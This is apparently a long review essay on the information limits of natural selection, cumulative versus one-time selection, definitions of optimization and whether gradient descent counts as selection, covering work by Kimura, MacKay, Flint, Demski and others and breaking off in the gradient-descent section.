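A useful variant often improves survival by only a percent or so, which is hardly noticeable in a single generation, but the advantage compounds. If carriers of a variant leave 1 percent more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. A variant that started in one individual out of 10,000 would then be in two-thirds of the population, if it survived the early generations, when chance eliminates most rare variants with such a small advantage.

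On a fixed set of variants, a thousand rounds of weak selection amount to one severe filter. Further progress therefore depends on mutation or sex to keep producing new genomes. Biologists have disagreed since the 1960s about how fast information can build up this way.

### The case for one bit per generation

The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection can add at most about one bit per generation, where a generation is the time in which a population could double. In the simplest version of the argument, types copy themselves exactly and parents produce twice as many young as can survive. Even a type that never loses a member can then only double its share each generation. A type that starts as one in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over, and picking out one in 1,024 takes ten bits.

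In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, Worden defends a similar limit for species that reproduce sexually. He counts only information that shows in the organism. A species gains one bit if it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue, or if the spread of its body weights halves. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, the long-term gain for the whole species is at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation.

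In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the limit on how much information selection can gain per generation to estimate how much meaningful information a genome can hold. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. He estimated about 1 bit per generation for mammals.

Most of that selection goes into removing copying errors. According to an old principle in genetics, each harmful mutation causes one death, however mild it is. A mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them. Mammals miscopy roughly one DNA base in 100 million per generation, so a genome with 100 million meaningful bases picks up about one harmful error per birth. Yudkowsky took this to be about the most that one bit of selection can remove. At two bits per base, that would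 limit the meaningful part of the genome to 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument and got a different result. Each simulated pair had four offspring, and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection could maintain varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the limit instead of doubling it. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay asking readers not to cite his calculation.

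Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* later traced the failure to a hidden assumption that each death removes only one mutation. In fact, one death can remove many. Suppose that individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average and that sex mixes them at random. The number then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about 100, and the half with the fewest mutations carries about 80 fewer than the average. Losing the other half of the offspring can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per birth.

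### Why sex changes the answer

The physicist David MacKay had published a model with the same effect in 1999. Each genome in the model has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits.

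With 10,000 sites set at random, a genome has 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half averages 5,040. Sex recombines their genomes, so their offspring's scores spread out again and the next round of selection has almost as much variation to act on. Without sex, offspring would differ from their parents only by new mutations, and useful mutations in separate lineages could never come together. In a large, well-mixed sexual population, nearly every site would be good after about 200 generations, compared with 10,000 generations at one bit per generation.

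Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. The objection has some force, because an extra good site does not always add one bit. In the first generation the proportion of good sites rises from 50 to 50.4 percent, which is only about half a bit in total by the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier. But the information grows with the square of the shift, so after ten such generations it is about 46 bits. By the time every site is good, both ways of counting give about 10,000 bits, an average of 50 per generation.

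Worden mainly objects to the assumption that fitness adds up site by site. How a protein folds is not a sum of contributions from its parts. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes is missing, and Worden argues that fitness must be at least a product of many terms.

Multiplying the effects of good sites instead of adding them would not alone slow MacKay's model, however. The model keeps the fitter half of individuals, so only their ranking matters, and the ranking would be the same if each good site multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding one point. The fast rate fails when sites interact so strongly that one that helps in one genome is useless or harmful in another. In the extreme case, an organ is worthless until every part is right, so selection cannot favor partial progress toward it. Worden and MacKay therefore differ mainly over how often a variant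 remains useful when the rest of the genome changes.

MacKay blamed another assumption. In Worden's model, an individual's own genes determine its chance of having children, while in MacKay's, that chance depends on how its genes compare with its competitors'. Worden says this difference is irrelevant.

In an example that Worden admits is not rigorous, a new organ requires 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each improving fitness by 2 percent. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a gain of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to make a variant spread faster, but sex does let many variants spread at the same time, provided that each is useful without the others. A population with more than about 33 independent traits spreading at Worden's rate would gain more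 than one bit per generation.

Sex also affects how much information a genome can keep. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines that Alice, a geneticist in prison, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She selects flies for many generations and then releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount of information Alice can send Bob is the amount that selection can put into a single fly's genome. Because Bob catches only one fly, Alice can't spread the message across the population.

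In Watkins's model, a short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold about 0.69/*u* bits, where *u* is the mutation rate per site. At a rate of one in a thousand, this is about 690 bits. With sex and a very long genome, the limit rises to about 0.11/*u*², or 115,000 bits at the same rate. Each site is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but there are very many sites. Watkins compares such a genome to an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many unreliable symbols. The model mixes genes more thoroughly than real sex does, since a child can inherit each site from a different member of the population. Without sex, the limit grows only with the logarithm of population size divided by *u*.

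### A bound that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, one for how a population might evolve with selection and one for how it might evolve without it. Mutation and chance operate in both cases. If selection fixes 100 DNA bases and leaves the rest to chance, the genome contains 200 bits. If evolution ran again under the same conditions, those 100 bases would come out the same and the others would probably differ.

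The bound is

Δ*D* ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩

and its terms are as follows:

- Δ*D* is the information gained in one generation. It describes the whole population, meaning how common every genotype is. The information in a typical genome, or in an organism's visible traits, can never exceed it.
- *N* is the size of the population.
- *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 if each offspring has two parents and selection affects the choice of both. So *kN* is the number of times per generation that selection influences who becomes a parent.
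- *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequal fitness is. For each genotype, multiply its share of the population by its relative fitness *w* (its fitness divided by the average) and by log₂ *w*, then add up the results.
- The angle brackets denote an average over all the states that the population might be in by that generation, since evolution depends partly on chance.

Suppose that half of a population is 1 percent fitter than average and the other half 1 percent less fit. The cost *C* is then about 0.00007 bits. In a sexual population of 10,000, the bound allows a gain of up to 1.4 bits per generation. If only the fitter half reproduces, as in MacKay's model, *C* is 1 bit and the bound is 20,000 bits per generation, well above MacKay's result.

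*C* measures how far selection biases the choice of one parent, and a generation includes *kN* such choices, so the upper bound on the gain per generation is proportional to population size. A one-time filter, by comparison, gains only about the logarithm of the number of options. However, a population can gain far less than its upper bound.

The information gained per bit of cost falls short of its maximum mainly when selection is strong. Suppose a useful variant appears in one individual out of 100. Without selection, it has a 1 percent chance of eventually taking over. Letting only that individual reproduce guarantees that the variant takes over, which gains 6.6 bits of information at a cost of 6.6 bits, a ratio of one. Hledík and colleagues show that the ratio can reach 100, the size of the population, when selection is very weak. The information gained depends only on where the population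 ends up, but the cost includes everything selection does on the way. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making the variant spread quickly.

Many gentle pushes are efficient because the selection needed for a small push is proportional to the square of its size, and so is the information in a small shift away from chance. Ten equal pushes in the same direction need ten times as much selection as one, but they shift the odds ten times as far, which gives a hundred times as much information. In a real population, mutation and chance undo some of the shift between pushes, so the gain cannot keep growing this way indefinitely.

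Kimura and Worden left out chance, which Hledík and colleagues say is why their limits were so strict. Without chance, a variant spreads only as fast as selection drives it, so its whole spread has to come from differences in survival and reproduction.

Weak selection also maintains the most information relative to its cost. For a single site in a population of 100, with a mutation rate of one in 10,000, the ratio of information maintained to cost per generation is about 6,900 under strong selection and about 960,000 under weak selection. One site under weak selection holds very little information, but a trait can depend on many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good variant raised fitness by 1 percent. Selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, although each site held less than a tenth of a bit. In similar simulations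 without recombination, selection maintained less information at any given cost.

By their formula, a population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits could gain 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was surely strong and so had a high cost, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. They found no general limit on how much information a population can maintain at a given cost.

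### Estimating the information in a genome

A genome's information is also hard to measure directly. In *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) criticize the usual shortcut of counting the sites where a change would be harmful and allowing two bits for each. At least 7 percent of the human genome consists of such sites, so the shortcut gives at least 49 megabytes, about twice Yudkowsky's limit.

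Their counterexample is a model in which every site affects how every other site works. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million bases and accepts improvements one at a time until no single change helps, which takes only about 17 changes. Any further change would do harm, so the shortcut counts every site as being under selection and gives 10 million bits. But all except about 17 of the bases are still random. The final genome is fitter than its 15 million closest neighbours, and because the landscape is so disordered, that is no better than picking the best of 15 million entries in a single filter, or about 24 bits.

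Peck and Waxman propose a measure called *reproductive information*. They assign every possible type of organism a binary code word, with the shortest words going to the fittest types. An organism's reproductive information is how much shorter its code word is, on average, than it would be if the words were assigned at random. They prove that this always lies within 4 bits of log₂(Ω/*Q*), where Ω is the number of possible types and *Q* is the number at least as fit as the one observed.

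This is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization with every type equally likely under the baseline. The new derivation therefore supports using the same unit for filters and for evolution. But *Q* has the same practical difficulty as Yudkowsky's measure, since calculating it requires knowing how fit an enormous number of unobserved organisms would be. Peck and Waxman suggest using visible traits instead of complete genomes to make the measurement easier.

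### A century of selecting maize

The Illinois maize experiment shows how far repeated selection can move a real trait. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews its first hundred generations. In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began breeding four lines from one variety of maize, selecting for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. Each year the breeders analysed the ears of each line and planted seed from about one in five (most recently 12 out of 60), which is 2.3 bits of selection.

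The table gives the differences between the high and low lines in percentage points.

| Generation | Difference in oil | Difference in protein |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 28 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| 61 | 14.1 | 19.8 |

The original maize had about 4.7 percent oil and 10.9 percent protein. In field trials of the latest generations, around the hundredth, the high lines reached 22.4 percent oil and 26.9 percent protein. Other accounts give somewhat different end points, such as the 20 percent oil and 32 percent protein in *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. By generation 61, the lines were already outside the range of maize that had not been selected for these traits.

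A one-time filter on the same number of ears would have raised oil content far less. At 60 ears a year, a century of selection in one line involves about 6,000 ears. Dudley's figures imply that oil content in the original population had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. If it followed a bell curve, the best of 6,000 original ears would have had about 6.2 percent oil. The high-oil line ended up more than 40 standard deviations above the original average.

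The breeders did not bring in any new maize, and much of the progress could have come from combining variants that were already there. Dudley reports an estimate, made at generation 90, that oil content depended on 69 genes and that the favourable variant of each started at a frequency of about 22 percent. If the genes were independent, the chance that a single set of chromosomes had all 69 favourable variants would have been about one in 10⁴⁵, so the full combination almost certainly did not exist at the start, even though every variant did. Selection made the favourable variants more common, and sexual reproduction then brought them together.

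This estimate makes the simplifying assumption that the genes have equal and additive effects. Dudley also suggests that interactions between genes may partly explain why progress lasted so long. The review *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* says new mutations may have contributed. It cites a study that found at least 50 regions of the genome affecting oil, each accounting for no more than 2 percent of the difference between the lines. For this trait at least, that is close to the many small effects that MacKay's model assumes.

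After 48 generations, breeders began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction. All four lines eventually responded, which showed that they still contained variation. This is more surprising given the lines' narrow origins. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that by generation 17 each line descended from a single original ear on the mother's side, though many plants had supplied pollen.

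The low-oil and low-protein lines stopped changing by about generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the oil plateau to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts, and the protein plateau to what the plant can physically tolerate. By 2017, after 116 generations, the high-protein line seemed to have stopped responding too, although Heller found that its kernels still varied as much as before. Selection also changed traits the breeders were not selecting for. As oil in the high-oil line rose from 16.1 to 22.4 percent, starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 percent.

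### Selecting RNA in a test tube

Each generation of maize breeding involves both selection and recombination, so their effects are hard to separate. Separating the effects of selection and variation is easier in laboratory selection of RNA, because researchers can choose whether to add mutations between rounds.

In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak looked for new *ribozymes*, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. They started with more than 10¹⁵ random RNA sequences, each 220 units long, according to MIT News. There are about 10¹³² possible sequences of that length. *Constructing an RNA world* (Bartel and Unrau, 1999) describes the general method, which selects molecules that can modify themselves. In this case a molecule had to join itself to another piece of RNA. The researchers separated out the molecules that had done so, copied them and repeated the process.

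The early rounds only re-sorted the original pool. Ordinary copying made the successful sequences more common but was not meant to change them, so together these rounds formed a filter even though they involved reproduction. A pool of 10¹⁵ sequences could supply only about 50 bits, no matter how many of these rounds there were.

Repetition was still necessary because each round separated the molecules imperfectly. Suppose every working molecule passes each round, along with one in a thousand useless ones. A single working molecule among 10¹⁵ would then need five rounds to make up half the pool. Retesting job applicants with a noisy exam helps in the same way.

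In some later rounds, Bartel and Szostak deliberately used an error-prone method to copy the survivors. This produced sequences that had not been in the original pool, and selection could build on them. Some of the resulting ribozymes made the reaction 7 million times faster than it is without a catalyst. That speedup came from rounds both with and without added mutations, so it does not show how much the mutations contributed.

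### A projection for human embryos

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compared one round of selection with several in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They project that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points, the best of 100 would gain 18.8 and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3. These projections assume a genetic test accurate enough that its IQ predictions vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The first figure is higher than Branwen's 9 points because Shulman and Bostrom assume a more accurate test.

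In *iterated embryo selection*, scientists would turn cells from the selected embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would gain less than 65 IQ points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. They give only upper limits because they expect diminishing returns.

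If each round gained the full 11.5 points, five rounds would gain about 58. Each round before the last requires selecting two embryos as parents from about 20 candidates, so the whole process would use roughly 100 embryos. Selecting from a single batch of 100 gains 18.8 points, and gaining 58 that way would take around 10¹⁴ embryos.

The projection depends on conditions that the maize breeders could check every year but that nobody has checked here. The genetic effects have to keep adding up in combinations that no living person has, and the test has to remain accurate for them. Crossing also has to restore enough variation after each round, which would be difficult with embryos from only one couple. A gain of 130 IQ points would be far outside the range in which the scale has an established meaning. Selecting for one trait would probably also change others, as it did in the maize.

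## How definitions of an optimizer treat filters and evolution

Demski's comparison assumes that a filter and natural selection are both optimizers. Whether they are depends on the definition, and *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, says that researchers have not agreed on a formal one. Six simple cases show where the main proposals differ: a one-time filter, a stack of sieves, natural selection, a thermostat, a bottle cap, and a program that uses algebra to find a function's highest point.

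### A search inside the system

One way to define an optimizer is to compare the world with and without it. On this definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or in random pieces. Daniel Filan criticized definitions of this kind in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Under them, a bottle cap would be an optimizer for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would get out without it. A liver would also be an optimizer for its owner's income, because people without a working liver earn nothing.

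Filan later noticed that such definitions also exclude some things that are optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which someone freely does something that a hidden mechanism would otherwise have forced them to do. Similarly, suppose a backup thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails. Removing the main thermostat would not change the room's temperature, even though the main thermostat is controlling it.

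Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches for options that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They don't use outward behaviour as the test because any behaviour maximizes some objective. A bottle cap, for example, gets a perfect score on the objective "1 for doing exactly what this bottle cap does, 0 for anything else", but that objective doesn't help predict anything. A system that searches for high scores on a stored objective will probably keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations.

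This definition classifies some similar filters differently. A program that scores 1,000 job applications and keeps the best one is an optimizer, because it looks through options for a high score. A hard winter that kills all but the thickest-coated fox in 1,000 selects just as strongly, but it isn't an optimizer because nothing in the winter represents a score. A thermostat stores a target temperature but doesn't compare possible actions, so it isn't an optimizer either.

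Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer, though they call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that evolution doesn't meet their definition, because nature contains no explicit representation of fitness.

One commenter replied that explicit representation is a bad test even for computer programs. The example was a single line of code that replaces *y* with

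*y* × (1.5 − *xy*²/2)

Running the line repeatedly brings *y* closer to 1/√*x*. With *x* = 4 and a first guess of 0.3, four repetitions give 0.49998, close to the exact answer of 0.5. The code reduces the error without calculating it. The commenter suggested requiring only an objective that someone could work out fairly easily from the mechanism, without simulating the whole process. Natural selection would presumably pass this test, and a brick would still fail. The essay's author agreed that the requirement for an explicit objective needs changing.

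### Recovery after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) again defines optimization by behaviour, but with a stricter condition. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, into a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if you knock down a few walls of a half-built house overnight, the builders will put them back, and a tree cut off at the base can grow a new trunk.

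Flint treats the optimizing system as a whole because some systems, such as a tree, can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Optimization also comes in degrees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes the system stronger because it can then cope with more kinds of disturbance. The bottle cap doesn't count because the water is in its target states from the start, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back.

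Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate so as to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with another positive number while the program is running, the later steps correct it, provided that the steps are small enough. (A negative number can send the program to −√2, which reduces the function to zero just as well.)

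A filter may not recover from the same kind of interference. Suppose a program reads through 1,000 scored applications once and remembers the best so far. Halfway through, someone replaces the remembered application with a poor one. If the best application was in the first half, the program can no longer select it. The string-copying procedure from the start of this report can recover. If you spoil one letter of its current string, the next round will usually fix it, and if you replace the whole string with random letters, the procedure will reach the target again.

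Repeated selection that is not cumulative falls between cumulative selection and a one-time filter. Someone who draws 1,000 new random strings every day and keeps the best so far will eventually recover from any damage to the saved string. But even if only one letter is damaged, matching the old record will take about as many days as it took to set it. Flint's condition therefore distinguishes cumulative selection from a filter, while the requirement of an internal search does not.

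Whether Sober's cylinder of beads and sieves is an optimizing system depends on what you count as its state. Shaking the cylinder brings the smallest beads to the bottom from almost any starting arrangement, and does so again if you put them back on top. So if the state is where the beads are, the cylinder is an optimizing system much like the ball in the valley. It isn't one if the state is how small the beads are, because shaking won't produce another small bead if you swap the smallest one for a large one.

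Flint's own cases have the same problem. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit when knocked off course. A critic answered that drag will eventually bring most satellites down, so they are optimizing systems if the target is a heap of scrap on the Earth's surface. Another commenter pointed out that you can add any number of irrelevant variables to a system's description and stipulate that the system resets them all to zero. This makes the basin as large as you like compared with the target, so the system looks like an extremely powerful optimizer.

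One reader proposed that, for natural selection, the basin is every arrangement of living things on a planet, and the target is any roughly stable community of species. A predator that becomes too good at hunting eats all its prey and dies out, and the remaining species settle into a new balance. Evolution qualifies as an optimizer on this reading, but the target doesn't require eyes or brains, and intelligence is only one of many outcomes life might have reached.

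Flint's definition also doesn't require the target to be a good solution. On a trap problem, for example, the one-parent evolutionary algorithm reliably returns to the string of all 1s, which differs from the best string in every bit.

A long review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition is not new, because mathematicians who study how systems change over time already call such a target set an *attractor*. The reviewer considers the condition about disturbances redundant, since a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance still tends towards the target set by definition. The reviewer also objects that a system either reaches the target set or doesn't, whereas outcomes can be better or worse by degrees. A further objection is that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments towards its goal without knowing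 beforehand which one it is in. Without a learning requirement, the reviewer argues, the risk from powerful optimizers would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different solutions.

### Movement up an ordering

Alex Altair's simpler definition requires neither a target nor recovery. Under this definition, optimization happens whenever a system's state moves up some ordering over time. Any two states must be comparable, but the ordering can contain ties and doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up the ordering "lower is better", and a rocket that carries rock samples back to Earth moves up an ordering in which nearly every state is equally bad.

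The amount of optimization is the difference between the bits of the later state and the bits of the earlier one. For a move from state *x* to state *y*, this is

log₂ [P(at least as good as *x*) / P(at least as good as *y*)]

Suppose the states are the results of three coin flips and more heads are better. Seven of the eight possible results have at least one head, and only one has three heads. Going from one head to three therefore gains log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and going back loses the same amount.

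This definition counts a filter as optimization. Picking the best of 1,000 random draws gains about 9 bits over a typical draw. A stack of ten sieves gains the same total as its finest sieve alone, because the gains along a path add up to the gain from its start to its end. Altair's measure therefore does not show whether a process's earlier rounds were necessary.

Under this definition, the bottle cap doesn't count as optimizing because the water stays where it was. A thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees on a cold night doesn't count either, despite the heating this takes. It counts only when it warms up a cold room. To count holding a state steady as optimization, you have to say what would have happened otherwise, and Altair accepts that choosing this comparison needs great care.

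Natural selection moves up an ordering only if all its changes are steps up in the same ordering, and sometimes no such ordering exists. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males do well against blue ones, blue against yellow, and yellow against orange, so the most common colour changes in a repeating cycle. For every change to be a step up, orange would have to rank above blue, blue above yellow, and yellow above orange, which no ordering allows. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* uses the lizards as evidence that evolution has no fixed goal. Flint's definition can still include this case, since a target set may consist of states that the system cycles through.

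A commenter on the lizard argument brought up AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its opponent changed whenever it improved, so its training could in principle have cycled too, but any sensible definition should count that training as optimization. The essay's author conceded the point and lost much of their confidence in the lizard argument.

You can also choose an ordering after the fact. If you rank a system's states by when they occurred, whatever the system did counts as a steady climb up the ranking. According to both Altair and *Defining optimization*, a good definition can rule this out. *Defining optimization* does accept another odd result, that every attractor is an optimizer, including a ball in a valley. It reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting optimizers.

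### Selection and control

Demski distinguishes selection, which can try many options, from control, which gets a single path. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has to steer using its sensor readings, every adjustment affects what it can do next, and the result is known only when it is too late to change anything.

The baseline is much harder to define for control than for selection. With selection, the options already exist, so you can draw one at random and see how much better the winner is. To show that a missile hit a small target, you have to imagine flights that never happened. A missile that moved its fins at random would usually miss by a long way, but one that flew straight ahead might often come close, so how impressive the real missile looks depends on which baseline you choose. *Selection vs Control* adds that a controller need not contain any representation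 of its objective, so an observer may have to guess the objective too.

Demski ranks controllers roughly by how much they resemble agents. Bottle caps rank lowest because they have no real sensors or moving parts, followed by thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs. A chess program is a controller because it has to win the game it is playing and can't take moves back. But it chooses each move by comparing an enormous number of possible moves, which is selection. According to Demski, using selection this way is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

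A controller does its internal selection on a model of the world, so its choice can fail where the model is wrong. A robot may pick the best of a thousand routes on its map and still run into a wall that the map doesn't show. Demski thinks that people who mix up selection and control often confuse a model with the world in this way.

Selection also produces controllers, as when natural selection produces a plant or training in a simulator produces a neural network that steers a robot. An efficient search, in turn, contains some control. Testing an option takes time that the search cannot get back, so it has to choose well what to test next. *Estimation-of-distribution algorithms*, for example, build a model of which options tend to score well and use it to pick the next ones to test.

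This helps to explain why a filter is weak. Its draws don't depend on earlier results, so it has no control over what it tries next. The string-copying procedure has a crude form of control, because it tries only strings close to the last winner.

Demski tried several ways to make the boundary precise and found exceptions to all of them:

- Selection might be the kind that gets perfect feedback on each option. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and the usual methods of training neural networks get noisy feedback but still count as selection.
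- Control might be the kind where earlier choices affect later ones. But consider a gambler choosing between slot machines whose odds never change. No choice affects the value of a later one, yet this is a control problem because each pull wins or loses real money.
- Selection might be the kind where only the end result matters. Demski likes this version best, but natural selection doesn't fit it, since organisms have to survive in every generation along the way.

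Demski's best attempt at defining selection excludes the standard example of powerful selection. Demski finally suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process rather than two types of process, but admits to still being somewhat confused about this.

### Strong optimization without rounds

The function 600,000*x* − *x*², where *x* is a whole number from 1 to a million, has a slope of 600,000 − 2*x*. The slope is zero at *x* = 300,000, where the function peaks. A program that can do this algebra finds the best of a million options, which is 20 bits of optimization, without testing any of them. A filter would need about a million random draws for a good chance of finding it. A search that repeatedly compares two neighbouring numbers and discards the downhill half of the range would need about 40 tests.

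This program doesn't fit the definitions well. It contains the objective as a formula but doesn't search, so Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it, though they say in a footnote that they are unsure whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective. Flint's definition also excludes it, because changing a number halfway through the calculation makes the answer wrong. Altair's definition requires an earlier, worse answer to improve on, which the program never had.

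*Selection vs Control* deals best with the algebraic solver. Demski observes that selection gradually turns into control as testing requires more resources. In the extreme case, a process can't test anything and has to get its one answer right using the information it has about the objective, such as the objective's source code. The algebraic solver works this way.

| Case | Internal search | Recovery after a disturbance | Movement up an ordering | Selection or control |
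|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time filter | Only if it stores a score | Usually not | Yes | Selection |
| Stacked sieves | No | For the beads' positions, not their sizes | Yes | Selection |
| Natural selection | Not strictly | Yes, if conditions are stable | Yes, unless it goes in cycles | Selection |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Only while the temperature is changing | Control |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Hardly either |
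| Algebraic solver | No | No | Only from an invented starting point | Control |

Iteration is a poor general criterion for a powerful optimizer. The solver optimizes strongly without any rounds, and the sieves run through many rounds of which only the last contributes to the result. However, a selection process without access to the formula has few ways to optimize strongly other than iteration.

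When a commenter raised such solvers, Flint replied that they are very rare in practice. Flint wrote that even for linear equations, programmers avoid the exact method because it magnifies rounding errors, and use repeated approximation instead. This is overstated, because a version of the exact method is still the standard choice for ordinary systems of linear equations. The reply also conflates repetition with selection. A long division program repeats a step for every digit but never compares candidate answers.

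A better reply is that the rounds of selection happened before the solver existed. Somebody wrote the program, using mathematics that people had developed by trial and error and a brain that natural selection had produced. *Optimisation*, a 2026 essay on selection and prediction, claims that every optimizer that works by prediction originally came from selection. Hubinger and colleagues treat the bottle cap similarly, crediting the person who searched for a design that would hold water.

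But the cap does one fixed job, while the solver can handle functions that nobody had thought of when the programmer wrote it. The solver's history explains why it exists and can do algebra, but the formula explains why the answer is 300,000 and not 400,000.

Counting past rounds would also erase the contrast between filters and natural selection. The people who design hiring tests have evolved brains too, so every such test would count as a product of billions of years of selection. The reply is right, though, that if no optimizer exists yet, nobody knows of any process except cumulative selection that could produce one as capable as a mathematician.

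### Selective and predictive optimization

*Optimisation* distinguishes two ways that behaviour can be good at achieving something. It may follow from predictions about what will work, as when a hacker breaks into a secure system, or a process may have selected it because it worked, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Many cases involve both. Dog breeders, for example, select dogs, but they also predict which parents will have good puppies.

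The essay warns against treating a selected system as a predictive one. A selected system may reliably produce results it does not intend. It can also contain the results of extensive searching even though no calculation is visible in it now. And it generalizes worse. When conditions change, a predictive optimizer will find new ways to reach its goal, but a selected one will often repeat what used to work. For example, evolution gave people appetites that helped them survive and reproduce, and those appetites now lead some people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts.

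The essay supports its claim about generalization with examples but no measurements. It also makes an exception for predictive optimizers, which generalize only within their model of the world. The robot with the wrong map fails however well it plans. And if all predictive optimizers came from selection, then selection can produce systems that generalize well. The claim therefore has to be limited to selected systems that don't make predictions themselves.

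Two comments suggest when it might hold. One proposes that selection produces a predictive system when conditions vary so much from place to place that no fixed set of habits would be enough. Another, in the discussion of *Optimisation*, describes selection as a special case of prediction in which the only prediction is that the future will be just like the past. This works if conditions change very slowly, and it encourages solutions that fit only those conditions. Together, the comments imply that poor generalization comes from selection under constant conditions, not from selection itself. That seems more plausible than the essay's general claim, and running the same selection process in constant and varied environments could test it.

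Other commenters doubted that the division is clean. One asked whether prediction is itself a kind of internal selection, since people often predict by considering several hypotheses and keeping the one that fits best. Another replied that a predictive optimizer may well contain selection, but is defined by also having beliefs about the outside world. Prediction can also set up selection. The organizer of an art contest predicts that a contest will turn up good art, the contest selects, and the artists try to predict what the judges will like. The essay itself calls the binary imperfect. Commenters disagreed most sharply over whether gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, counts as selective at all.

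A filter and natural selection are both selective, so this distinction doesn't separate weak optimization from strong. The difference between weak and strong optimization matters for the essay's advice to estimate how much optimization has gone into a tradition before abandoning it because nobody can explain it. Suppose a hundred villages each have their own way of preparing a poisonous root, and only the village with the safest method survives. This filter supplies less than 7 bits of optimization. Now suppose the survivors found a hundred new villages, each with a slightly altered version of the method, and the process repeats for many generations. The method could come to include steps that nobody would have discovered by chance, and the villagers might not know why those steps work.

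## Whether gradient descent works by selection

Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks by *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to a network's weights, each in the direction that most reduces the measured error. Each change builds on the earlier ones, as in cumulative selection. But gradient descent adjusts one network at a time and doesn't compare it with others.

### One update, step by step

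Take a network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies the input. The only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, so the right weight is 3. The *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so increasing *w* a little will reduce the loss. The update is

*w* → *w* − *η* × slope

where *η* is the *learning rate*, a small number that the engineer chooses. With *η* = 0.05, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next update takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1. In a real network every weight has its own slope, and the full list of slopes is the *gradient*.

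Gradient descent clearly has retention, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. The test is the loss, which engineers usually measure on a small random batch of examples at each step. (This common version is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD.) Variation is harder to find. Each update produces one new setting of the weights, which the program calculates instead of choosing at random. The program keeps that setting even if the loss rises. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight in the example would jump to 5.8, the loss would rise to 31, and the next update would start from there.

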